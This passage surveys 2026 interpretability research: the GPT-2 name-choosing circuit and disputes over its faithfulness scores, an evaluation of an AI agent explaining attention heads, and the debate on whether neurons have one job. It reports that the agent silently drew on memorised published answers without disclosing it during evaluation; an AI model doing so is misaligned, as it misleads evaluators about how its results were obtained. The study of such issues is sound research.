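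The traditional way to narrow the candidates is to prefer the simplest, but several often tie. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that a completely different algorithm should be rejected just because it uses one more neuron. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025; Jaburi also worked on the unified account) favours compact proofs because a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. Two equally simple explanations could still give equally good proofs.

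Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should spell out each step from an observation to a claim about a mechanism. They ask researchers to treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis, and then to establish whether the network uses the information in that unit, what the unit does with it, how the units work together, and which parts of the account hold across different networks. At every step, the result may depend on how researchers measure it.

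One of their examples comes from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one region of the brain disrupts a bird's song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions, so its effect on the song did not show what the silenced region does. Similarly, the removal experiments on the permutation networks showed that certain neurons matter, but two accounts of what those neurons do remained possible. Wu and colleagues made progress on the next step, explaining how the neurons work together. The principles of Hu and colleagues help to locate such gaps in an explanation, but do not include a rule for choosing between two accounts that pass every step.

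Such a rule may be unnecessary. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if they predict the network's behaviour and help people control it equally well. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics are a precedent, since they describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. The developers of DAS defended their method partly on pragmatic grounds. *The Dead Salmons* also takes the pragmatic view, but adds that claims of usefulness must be tested against a control, since a method may do well on a practical task without finding anything in the network.

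Whether explanations work equally well depends on which tests people have tried so far. The representation and coset accounts seemed equally good when researchers looked only at the scores and the effect of removing neurons. Wu and colleagues distinguished both from the unified account by asking how often networks learn each representation and how much accuracy each explanation could guarantee.

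## Groups of attention heads that pick the right name

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted them into seven groups with different roles. Unlike the permutation networks, GPT-2 small learned from ordinary text and does many other things, and nobody has turned this explanation into a proof. Researchers have tested the explanation in many other ways, with conflicting results about how good it is.

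### The task and the seven groups

Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. Its preference averaged 3.56 on the same logarithmic scale used for the misleading swaps on this task.

A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. The groups below carry out these steps in roughly this order.

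| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", find the token after the first one and give the same signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", read that signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
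| Name movers | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Do the same, but make the name less likely |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are disabled |

The researchers worked backwards from the output. They replaced one head's activation with its activation on a sentence with three unrelated names, let the change reach only certain later components, and measured how far the preference for the right name fell. They then tested the roles they had assigned to the heads. For the name movers, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five most likely tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

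The S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, one about the position of the first "John" and one about the name itself. Replacing their output with output from altered sentences gave a preference of about

2.31 × *position* + 0.99 × *name*

where each signal counts as 1 if it is intact and −1 if it is inverted, and the name signal counts as 0 if it refers to an unrelated name. With both inverted, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

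The circuit contains no neurons. Wang and colleagues left every neuron layer running in their tests, and the model fails the task without the neuron layers after the first. Their explanation therefore covers only what the attention heads contribute.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. The average doesn't show which name is repeated, but it keeps what these sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. Let *M* be the full model, *C* the circuit, and *F* the average preference when all heads outside the given set are ablated. The three criteria are:

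- Faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- Completeness: |*F*(*M* without *K*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)| is small for every set *K* of heads in the circuit.
- Minimality: for every head *v* in the circuit, there is a set *K* for which |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*C* without *K* and *v*)| is large.

The completeness test is meant to expose redundancy, as in an OR gate. Suppose the model has two parallel routes to the answer and the circuit includes only one of them. If *K* is that route, removing *K* from both the circuit and the model makes the circuit fail, while the model still succeeds through the other route.

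The circuit's preference was 0.46 below the model's, so it recovered 87% of the model's performance. Completeness was harder to establish, because 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets. Removing random subsets or entire groups affected the circuit and the model similarly. But when the researchers chose heads to remove one at a time, trying to make the difference between the circuit and the model as large as possible, it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's normal preference. The resulting sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't interpret them.

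A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the negative or backup name movers, differed from the model by only 0.1, so it is the better explanation by faithfulness alone. Removing random subsets or whole groups showed that it was incomplete, although the worst-case search found equally large differences for both circuits. In the minimality test, every head changed the preference by at least 1% of its normal value for some choice of *K*, usually the rest of its group.

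Wang and colleagues also used the explanation to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

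### What the backup heads do

Ablating all three name movers lowered the preference by only 5%, because other heads made up for the loss. Wang and colleagues guessed that the model had learned to work without some of its parts because training randomly switched parts of it off.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a different explanation: the later component works against the earlier signal all the time, and ablating the signal removes what it was opposing. They vary the signal's strength λ, from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (halfway) to −1 (its value on an input with the opposite answer), and find that the later component's contribution to the answer is close to a straight line:

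contribution = *own* + γλ

Suppose *own* is 1 and γ is −1.5. The component normally contributes −0.5, slightly opposing the answer, but it contributes 1 when the signal is 0. Someone who compares only these two cases will think a backup has switched on, although the component follows the same rule in both.

Most of the evidence comes from larger models that judge whether statements are true. On the name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the line, all with a negative γ. For those seven, "backup" describes what a researcher sees after an ablation but poorly describes what the heads normally do. The other three may need a different explanation.

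### How the score depends on the ablation

The 87% figure depends on details of the test, which Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Scores rose when they ablated the connections between components instead of the components themselves. Scores fell when the replacement values came from a single other sentence instead of an average, and when the test ignored the token positions at which each head should act. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which ablates connections and respects positions, had a median score well over 100%, so the circuit exaggerated the model's preference.

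The score even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's preference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging first gives (2 + 2) / (4 + 1), or 80%. Computing the percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by computing the percentages first. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so a good average partly reflects overshoots on some sentences cancelling out shortfalls on others.

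Scores also depended on the sentences used, and were consistently higher when the repeated name came first. The same pattern appears in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), which used an automatic method to look for circuits in GPT-2. A circuit found on sentences with the repeated name second had a faithfulness of −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences with the repeated name first.

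Miller and colleagues conclude that the correct set of connections depends on how the heads outside the circuit are ablated, even in a compiled network. Setting those heads to zero also destroys the information that a name comes next, so a circuit can pass only if it includes the components that supply this information. Replacing the heads with averages preserves it, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the ablation, and scores from different studies are rarely comparable.

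### Errors the circuit does not reproduce

An explanation of the model's behaviour should also cover the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often the circuit of 26 heads picks the same name as the model, with separate results for sentences the model gets right and sentences it gets wrong.

| Replacement for the other heads | Faithfulness | Same name, model right | Same name, model wrong |
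|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Values from another sentence | 0.64 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Constants trained to match the model's output | 0.91 | 100% | 10.0% |

The circuit mostly gives the right answer on sentences the model gets wrong. This doesn't show up in average scores because the model errs on fewer than 1% of sentences. The last row also shows that making the replacement values fit the model better doesn't help.

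Zhang and colleagues then restored omitted heads at 63 combinations of head and token position. On new sentences, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, and its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. With two possible names, a circuit could also reproduce errors just by favouring the repeated name, but the restored heads did better than a control that added such a bias. So heads outside the original circuit influence which name the model picks, at least in the rare cases where it picks the wrong one.

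### Formal hypothesis tests

Wang and colleagues' criteria don't specify how small a difference has to be. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits.

A circuit passes the equivalence test if it outperforms the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs. The name circuit did so on 24% and failed. The independence test ablates the circuit and checks whether the performance of the rest of the model is unrelated to the full model's. It was still related (*p* = 0.01), so the rest of the model retains some information about the task. The minimality test adds random connections to the circuit and compares the effect of removing each original connection with that of removing an added one. Some original connections mattered no more than the random ones, and the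 researchers could remove about 20% of them without making the circuit less faithful.

The name circuit failed all three tests, while two compiled circuits passed them all. Its failure on minimality doesn't contradict the findings of Wang and colleagues, who tested heads instead of connections and could choose a favourable *K* for each head.

An explanation can fail these strict tests and still be informative, so Shi and colleagues also compared the circuit with random ones. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The damage done by removing a circuit is a poor measure of its quality, because ablating this circuit had a larger effect than ablating the entire model when the replacement values came from sentences with other names.

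### An agent that explains the heads

All of these tests check whether the circuit contains the right heads. Every score would stay the same if the descriptions of what the name movers and the duplicate token heads do were swapped. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, studied whether a language model can work out the heads' roles by itself, and whether agreement with human experts is a good test of its answers.

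The study used six published circuits. Two of them solve the name task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four each do a different task: completing a year later than a given one, forming acronyms, recalling the colour of an object, and tracking which object is in which box. The study left the backup heads out of the name circuit in GPT-2 small, which leaves 18 heads in six groups.

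The agent, Claude Opus 4.1, received one component at a time, along with 20 example prompts. It could see which tokens a head attends to and which tokens the head's output makes more likely, and could replace the head's output on one prompt with its output on another. In each round, the agent studied the results, proposed several hypotheses and chose new experiments, including some on prompts it wrote itself. It needed 4.5 rounds per component on average. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions. A judge, GPT-5, matched each description to one of the human descriptions for that circuit.

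Haklay and colleagues computed three scores. The first is the share of components whose own description the judge matches to the right human group. The second does the same for the descriptions of the agent's groups. If the agent forms groups *K*₁ to *K*ₘ, then

group accuracy = (1/*m*) Σⱼ (1/|*K*ⱼ|) Σ [judge's group for *c* = human group for *c*]

where the inner sum runs over the components *c* in *K*ⱼ and the bracket counts 1 if the two are the same. Suppose the agent forms a group of four heads, three of which belong to the human group the judge picks, and a second group with one head, which is right. The score is (0.75 + 1) / 2, or 0.875. Small groups count as much as large ones.

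The third score compares only the groupings, not the descriptions, so an agent can score well while misunderstanding what every group does. The score is the largest share of components that can be placed in matching groups by pairing each of the agent's groups with at most one of the experts' groups. If the experts have {A, B, C} and {D, E} and the agent has {A, B} and {C, D, E}, the best pairing matches A, B, D and E, for a score of 0.8.

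The agent scored fairly well on all three but seldom agreed with the experts completely. It also did no better overall than a single pass in which Claude wrote its description from a fixed set of experimental results. *automating interpretability with agents 2* reports a similar result for SAE features, where an agent that could run experiments only matched the scores of a pipeline without an agent.

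### Why agreement with experts is a weak test

One reason is that the experts may be wrong. In Pythia-160M, earlier researchers labelled one head a "previous token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 ordinary texts, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label came from the name task, so ordinary text is not an entirely fair test of it, but it is clearly not a general description of the head. In the box-tracking circuit, the experts put 40 heads in a group that is supposed to fetch the right object. On 500 prompts, one of these heads attended most to the right object 90% of the time and another did so only 2% of the time, so an agent that describes the second head accurately loses points for disagreeing with the experts.

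The comparison also covers only the final answer. For one name mover, the agent tested sentences about companies as well as people and concluded that the head works only for human names. The single pass can't run such checks, but the scores don't reflect this advantage. *The Story is Not the Science* proposes evaluating interpretability research by its code and data as well as its written account, which would address this.

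The most serious problem is that Claude already knew the answer. When asked about the name circuit without experiments or web access, it correctly listed the name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and previous token heads by number. It also listed the three duplicate token heads, along with two wrong ones. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the circuit. Yet Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms. On the box-tracking task, it said it didn't know the circuit but often guessed a mechanism much like the published one.

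To find out whether Claude used the experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with a shuffled copy:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy on the name task fell substantially when α was above 0.7, for both the agent and the single pass. The noise shouldn't have mattered if Claude was only reciting, so memory can't explain everything. Accuracy hardly changed at lower values of α, which is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the right name and α is 0.6. The right name keeps at least 0.36, while the shuffled copy adds as much as 0.54 to a random token. If the shuffle differs between prompts, only the right name consistently gets this much attention, so a careful reader could still recover the pattern. The stable accuracy may therefore come from memory or from good analysis.

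When researchers plant circuits in a model themselves, the labels aren't disputed and the answers haven't already been published. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* tests agents on 84 such circuits, but they have fewer than two components on average, so there is little to group.

### Exchanging the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no human account. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. A head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (KQ) and another that determines what it copies from there (OV). The researchers exchanged each set separately for every pair of heads in a circuit, on 40 prompts, and compared the next-token probabilities before and after. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is

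distance(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD(KQ exchanged) + √JSD(OV exchanged))

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart.

A grouping is good if heads are closer to their own group than to others. The silhouette score measures this. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is

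(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

and the grouping's score is the average over heads. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups, about 0 for overlapping ones, and negative if heads tend to be closer to another group. The table gives average scores, with the experts' single grouping for comparison. The last column is the rank correlation, across runs, between a grouping's silhouette score and its agreement with the experts' grouping.

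| Circuit | Random | Experts | Agent | Single pass | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

(The year circuit is missing. Its attention heads form a single group, so there is nothing to compare them with.)

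The experts' groups scored clearly higher than random ones, which is evidence that they reflect something in the model. But 0.21 is a modest score. It means the nearest other group is only about a quarter farther from a head than the head's own group. The agent's groupings varied a lot between runs, and its best grouping for acronyms scored 0.30, well above the experts' 0.16. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to choose among runs.

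On four circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores agreed better with the experts' groupings. This supports the new test only as far as the experts' groupings can be trusted, and the researchers had just given reasons to doubt them. On the name task in Pythia-160M, there was no significant correlation (*p* = 0.81). This may be partly because four of the seven expert groups there contain only one head, so there are no other heads in the group to measure its distance from.

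The distance between two heads also reflects how much they affect the output, as well as what they do. Swapping two heads that barely affect the output changes almost nothing, so they count as close even if their functions are unrelated. Two heads with the same function may count as far apart if they are in different layers and need their input in different forms. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. A useful next check would be to run it on planted circuits with several heads per role, where the right grouping is known.

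## The 2026 dispute over whether single neurons have one job

The circuit for choosing a name consists of attention heads. Researchers seldom described circuits neuron by neuron, because they believed that a typical neuron does several unrelated things. In a well-known example from Anthropic (2023), one neuron in a small language model fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In 2026, several groups argued that most neurons in modern models have one main job. The dispute that followed is about both the evidence and what should count as a job.

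### One unit and three collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that gave unit 221 in BERT's last layer its highest values. The top sentences among questions from the website Quora were about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages written for question answering began with a date and described an event. Those from novels described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Someone who saw only one of these lists would have felt confident labeling the unit.

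To find out how common this is, the researchers used four collections with a total of 624,712 sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a unit, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences, and the annotators didn't know which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for units, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four collections, a unit had 2.5 different patterns on average.

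Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each collection occupies its own region, and within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore often similar to each other, whether or not the direction is meaningful.

Some meanings carry over between collections. The researchers checked whether a word becomes steadily more or less common as a unit's value rises. This happened for 27% of word-unit pairs in novels and 23% in the question-answering passages. It happened in both collections, in the same direction, for 5.9% of pairs, compared with about 3% expected if the two collections were unrelated.

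Testing a label on held-out sentences from the same collection would not expose the problem, because they are the same kind of text. The label needs to be tested on other kinds. A varied collection helps, but *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which uses one, acknowledges that a neuron can still be misinterpreted if its highest activations all come from one kind of text.

A researcher can also control what the test texts contain. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes a design for testing concepts in computer code, such as the "for" loop. One set of programs contains "for" loops, and a second uses the word "for" in another role. Variable names, nesting and length follow the rates found in real code, and the two sets are matched for other constructs that tend to accompany a loop. A neuron that responds to the word "for" rather than to the loop would then fire on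 both sets.

The "neurons" that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied are numbers in the list that BERT computes for a special token representing the whole sentence. No fixed function acts on each of these numbers separately, so there is less reason to expect each to represent a concept. They are not entirely arbitrary, though: *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) studies similar patterns that recur along single coordinates in independently trained models. The 2026 claims are about the hidden units of neuron layers, where such a function acts on each unit. The BERT study is therefore a strong warning about test texts but only weak evidence that those hidden units are polysemantic.

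### Small circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested whether neurons make larger circuits than SAE features. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like" followed by "does" or "do". The researchers ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs. They calculated faithfulness as MIB does, but with neurons in place of connections and with ablated neurons held at their averages. Completeness here is the same fraction for the model without the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because removing it leaves nothing that helps with the task. (This completeness differs from the criterion in the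 study of the name circuit.)

Earlier comparisons had used a neuron layer's output, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features until the researchers also changed how they estimated each neuron's effect. The new method, RelP, replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations before computing gradients. About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons then gave almost perfect scores on both measures. (The count treats one neuron at two token positions as two.)

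This is good evidence that neurons can be a compact way to describe a circuit. It doesn't show much about whether each of the 200 has one job, because all the test sentences pose the same problem, so a neuron that also fired on Korean text would get the same score.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for groups of neurons without choosing a task in advance. A group is necessary if removing it substantially changes the next-token probabilities, and sufficient if keeping only that group in its layers leaves them about the same. In one case, six neurons plus four that are always on could replace all the neurons in six layers, with a median KL divergence of 0.053 (0 means the probabilities did not change). But many prompts remained unexplained, either because the model used too many neurons or because the search missed the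 right ones.

### A second look at famous examples

In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues more broadly that the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons, which Cammarata helped make famous, were misread. One is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another is a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Researchers took this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature among the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata reports that nothing later in the network reads the car feature from those dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

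Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would suggest. This is probably the essay's best evidence against superposition as the main cause of hard-to-interpret neurons, though it concerns an image classifier.

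For language models, the evidence is less direct. Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By this count, about 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The jobs often have small offshoots. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another, for the *Titanic*, seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool examined only the preceding text. Cammarata then noticed that the neuron often fires when "boat" comes next.

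Whether "iy" and "do it yourself" are one job is a matter of judgement. Cammarata says the percentages depend on that judgement and on how many weak activations are counted. Someone who knows a neuron's history may find a link that a reader of its label would never guess. The significance of the 90% figure also depends on how often the same judge would find a link between texts that activate different neurons.

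In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect each neuron to have one job. Linsefors thinks models use superposition in the running list of numbers they keep for each token, where space is scarcer, but not in the neurons. Using it everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If so, SAEs could be useful for the running list even if neurons don't need them.

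### Removing, detecting and simulating neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's more technical study, was published in November. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the model's neuron layers consists of many small blocks called experts. A component called the router picks a few experts for each token, and one shared expert is always on.

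In their first experiment, they kept only the most strongly activated 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts for each token and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss were 2, for example, this rise would lower the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

The 92.2% of neurons are not useless, because the researchers choose neurons separately for each token, and a neuron that is weak on one token may be strong on the next. The result justifies focusing on strong activations when explaining a neuron. But it does not test any explanation, because the researchers select neurons by their real activations and don't need to know what the neurons mean. An average can also hide large errors on a few tokens, as it did for the name circuit.

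Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents run experiments and write a description of each neuron. Given the description, a judge could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because even an imprecise description can rule out most random text. If a neuron fires on Colorado, the label "places in the United States" may do almost as well as "Colorado", since few random passages mention any American place. A harder test would replace the random text with passages about Utah.

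Even 95% accuracy can leave many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 100, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on passages that activate it and on passages that don't. Among 10,000 ordinary passages, the judge correctly accepts 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly accepts 495 of the other 9,900. The description's precision is then only 16%.

Simulation is more demanding, because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The researchers ablated a neuron, replaced its strong activations with simulated ones, and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

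share recovered = (damage repaired by the simulated activations) / (most damage that could be repaired)

On average, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. If ablation does 10 units of damage and at most 8 are repairable, a score of 73% means that the simulation repaired 5.8 units, or 58% of the total. The measure has an advantage over a plain correlation because it gives more weight to activations that affect the output. Like OpenAI's ablation score, though, it tests only whether the description predicts the activations.

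The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That is hard to do without knowing something about what activates a neuron. But it doesn't show that the description covers the neuron's ordinary activations, or that everything else that fits the description activates the neuron.

Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's jobs by tracing which earlier components activate it and which later ones use its output, then grouping similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but claim that a neuron's important activations serve a few purposes that a short description can cover.

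### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, used a different criterion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at *w*, the fixed list of numbers that a neuron multiplies by its activation and adds to the model's running list.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate the neuron make it look polysemantic, but judged by its effect on the model's output, it has one job, which is to make "John" more likely. Its automatic description in Choi and colleagues' database doesn't mention John.

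A neuron could also fail the new criterion while passing the old one. For example, it might fire only on French text but make both French words and the names of chemicals more likely. A label based on the texts that activate it would be simple and correct, but the neuron would add two unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found this pattern in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

That percentage can't be compared with older counts of polysemantic neurons, because those were based on how many unrelated things activate a neuron, while the new figure is based on how many unrelated concepts a neuron adds at the same moment. Part of the consistency also follows from the design of the network. Since *w* is fixed, a neuron can only add or subtract different amounts of the same list. The researchers had to show that the list usually reads as one concept.

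They read it with the J-lens, which estimates how a change in the running list affects what comes later, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), describing an improved version in *Circuits Updates*, point out that some positions give very noisy estimates that corrupt the average. The 1% therefore depends on the lens as well as on the neurons.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. To test how the model stores facts, they switched neurons off. They usually had to switch off many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so facts are distributed across neurons. But most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact, so people can still interpret a distributed fact one neuron at a time, although no single neuron contains it.

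The choice of criterion matters in practice. Someone can use the neuron to make the model write "John" without caring what activates it, but if they use it to detect discussions of password cracking, it will also flag passages from the Bible. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. They also report that neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

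Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, start from the opposite assumption, that most neurons mix several concepts. Their method, ROTATE, splits a neuron's weights into parts:

1. Use the neuron's weights to score every token, as VocabProj does.
2. Look for a nearby direction that gives a few tokens extreme scores and the rest ordinary ones. This is the first "channel".
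3. Exclude those tokens and search again, up to 50 times.

A language model then described each channel and wrote 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. Between 46% and 71% of the channels passed across two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The pass rate was 33% to 49% for parts taken from SAEs and 17% to 25% for random ones. Removing one channel from the weights disabled the matching behaviour and left other behaviour largely intact.

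These removals are direct evidence that a neuron's behaviour has separable parts, but they don't show that the parts are unrelated. Each round of ROTATE excludes the tokens already found, so it will return several channels even for a neuron with one broad subject. The "iy" neuron, for example, might yield one channel for "diy" and another for "do it yourself". Avrahamy and colleagues would count these separately, while Cammarata would treat them as a main job and an offshoot.

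### More neurons in larger models

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) tested the sparsity claim on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they have no experts and use all their neurons on every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

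| Family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Anyone trying to explain a whole prediction would therefore have far more to account for in the largest model.

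The count of 286,000 neurons is evidence against the idea that a large model's computation is small enough to read because only a small share of its neurons are active. It is compatible with the claim that each neuron has one job, since each of the 286,000 could have a clear job. It is also compatible with the 200-neuron circuit for verbs, because that circuit has to preserve only the choice between two forms of a verb, while the 286,000 neurons have to preserve the model's predictions in general.

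inneratom-ai also questions the figure of 92.2%. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. If it is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together and keeping the strongest would require 12%. The model is still sparse by these measures, but less so than the original figure suggests.

In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. They looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens by similarity, without using the router. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from testing them on a narrow range of tokens, similar to how BERT's units looked clear within a single collection. But an expert's neurons never process any other tokens, so this narrow range is part of how the model works. inneratom-ai has not repeated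 this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

### Texts unlike the training data

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, also pseudonymous, argues that the results depend on the texts Goodfire used. People want to understand models partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour, so explanations should work on unusual inputs. The post lists several kinds to try: gibberish, tokens that make models behave strangely, instructions that developers emphasised in training, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. For the last kind, a researcher could invent a random decision problem, show the model some observations and ask for the next one. The post also proposes comparing an explanation's predictions of the model's behaviour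 with those of someone who has only read the prompt.

testingthewaters reports no experiments, so the post gives a reason for more tests and no evidence that the neurons would fail them. The older BERT result makes the concern reasonable, even though it involved another kind of unit. Shone and Dunlap's criterion is less exposed to it in one respect, because *w* is the same for every text. But new texts can change which neurons fire and how later layers use what they add, so a neuron that reliably promotes "John" on ordinary text might contribute to something else on a prompt written to get around the safeguards.

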